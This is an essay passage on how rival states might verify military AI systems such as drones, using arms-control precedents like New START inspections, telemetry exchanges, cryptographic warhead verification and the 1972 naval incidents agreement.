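Arms-control inspectors have dealt with similar problems. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors learned their number but not their design. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications.

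Researchers have also applied cryptographic ideas to warhead verification. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed using neutrons to confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing anything about their design. A later experiment demonstrated the principle on metal cubes. In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggested that a state could declare its nuclear stockpile in a sealed list and open the list gradually as trust grew. This scheme is very close to a sealed evidence file and is also still a proposal.

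Rival states have shared test data on their nuclear missiles, which are at least as sensitive as the error rate of a drone, so the usual objection that rivals will never share such data is too strong. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow gave each other recordings of the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights, and mostly agreed not to encrypt the signals. New START continued the exchange for up to five launches a year, although American officials said they didn't need the data to verify the treaty's limits.

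The objection is much stronger if it means that rivals will not share *enough*. Satellites could check part of what each side declared about its missiles, since silos and submarines are visible from space, but they cannot show which software a drone is running. An army can also replace its software in an afternoon, whereas missiles take years to build, so an inspection's findings could be out of date within a day. The missile treaties set numerical limits that inspectors could compare their counts with, but states have not agreed on a limit for errors by military AI.

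Transparency between states also depends on their political relations. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Through a Glass, Darkly* cites scholars who think powerful states practise transparency when it serves their strategy, for instance to draw less open countries into exchanging information. If so, a rival will open its files when it expects to gain from the exchange, but the security reasons for secrecy described earlier will often outweigh the gain.

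States may be able to reduce the risk of a crisis by sharing much less than an evidence file. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks. Their officers then met every year to discuss incidents. Neither navy had to explain how its ships worked, because each could see whether the other was keeping to the rules. States could similarly agree that drones near a border will turn back if they lose contact, and that the owner will report any that don't.

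In the opening example, the drone army could call the neighbour when its drone strays, or before it moves tanks based on marks made in a dust storm. A call like this is easy to fake, so the neighbour would have to judge it partly by whether earlier calls were true.
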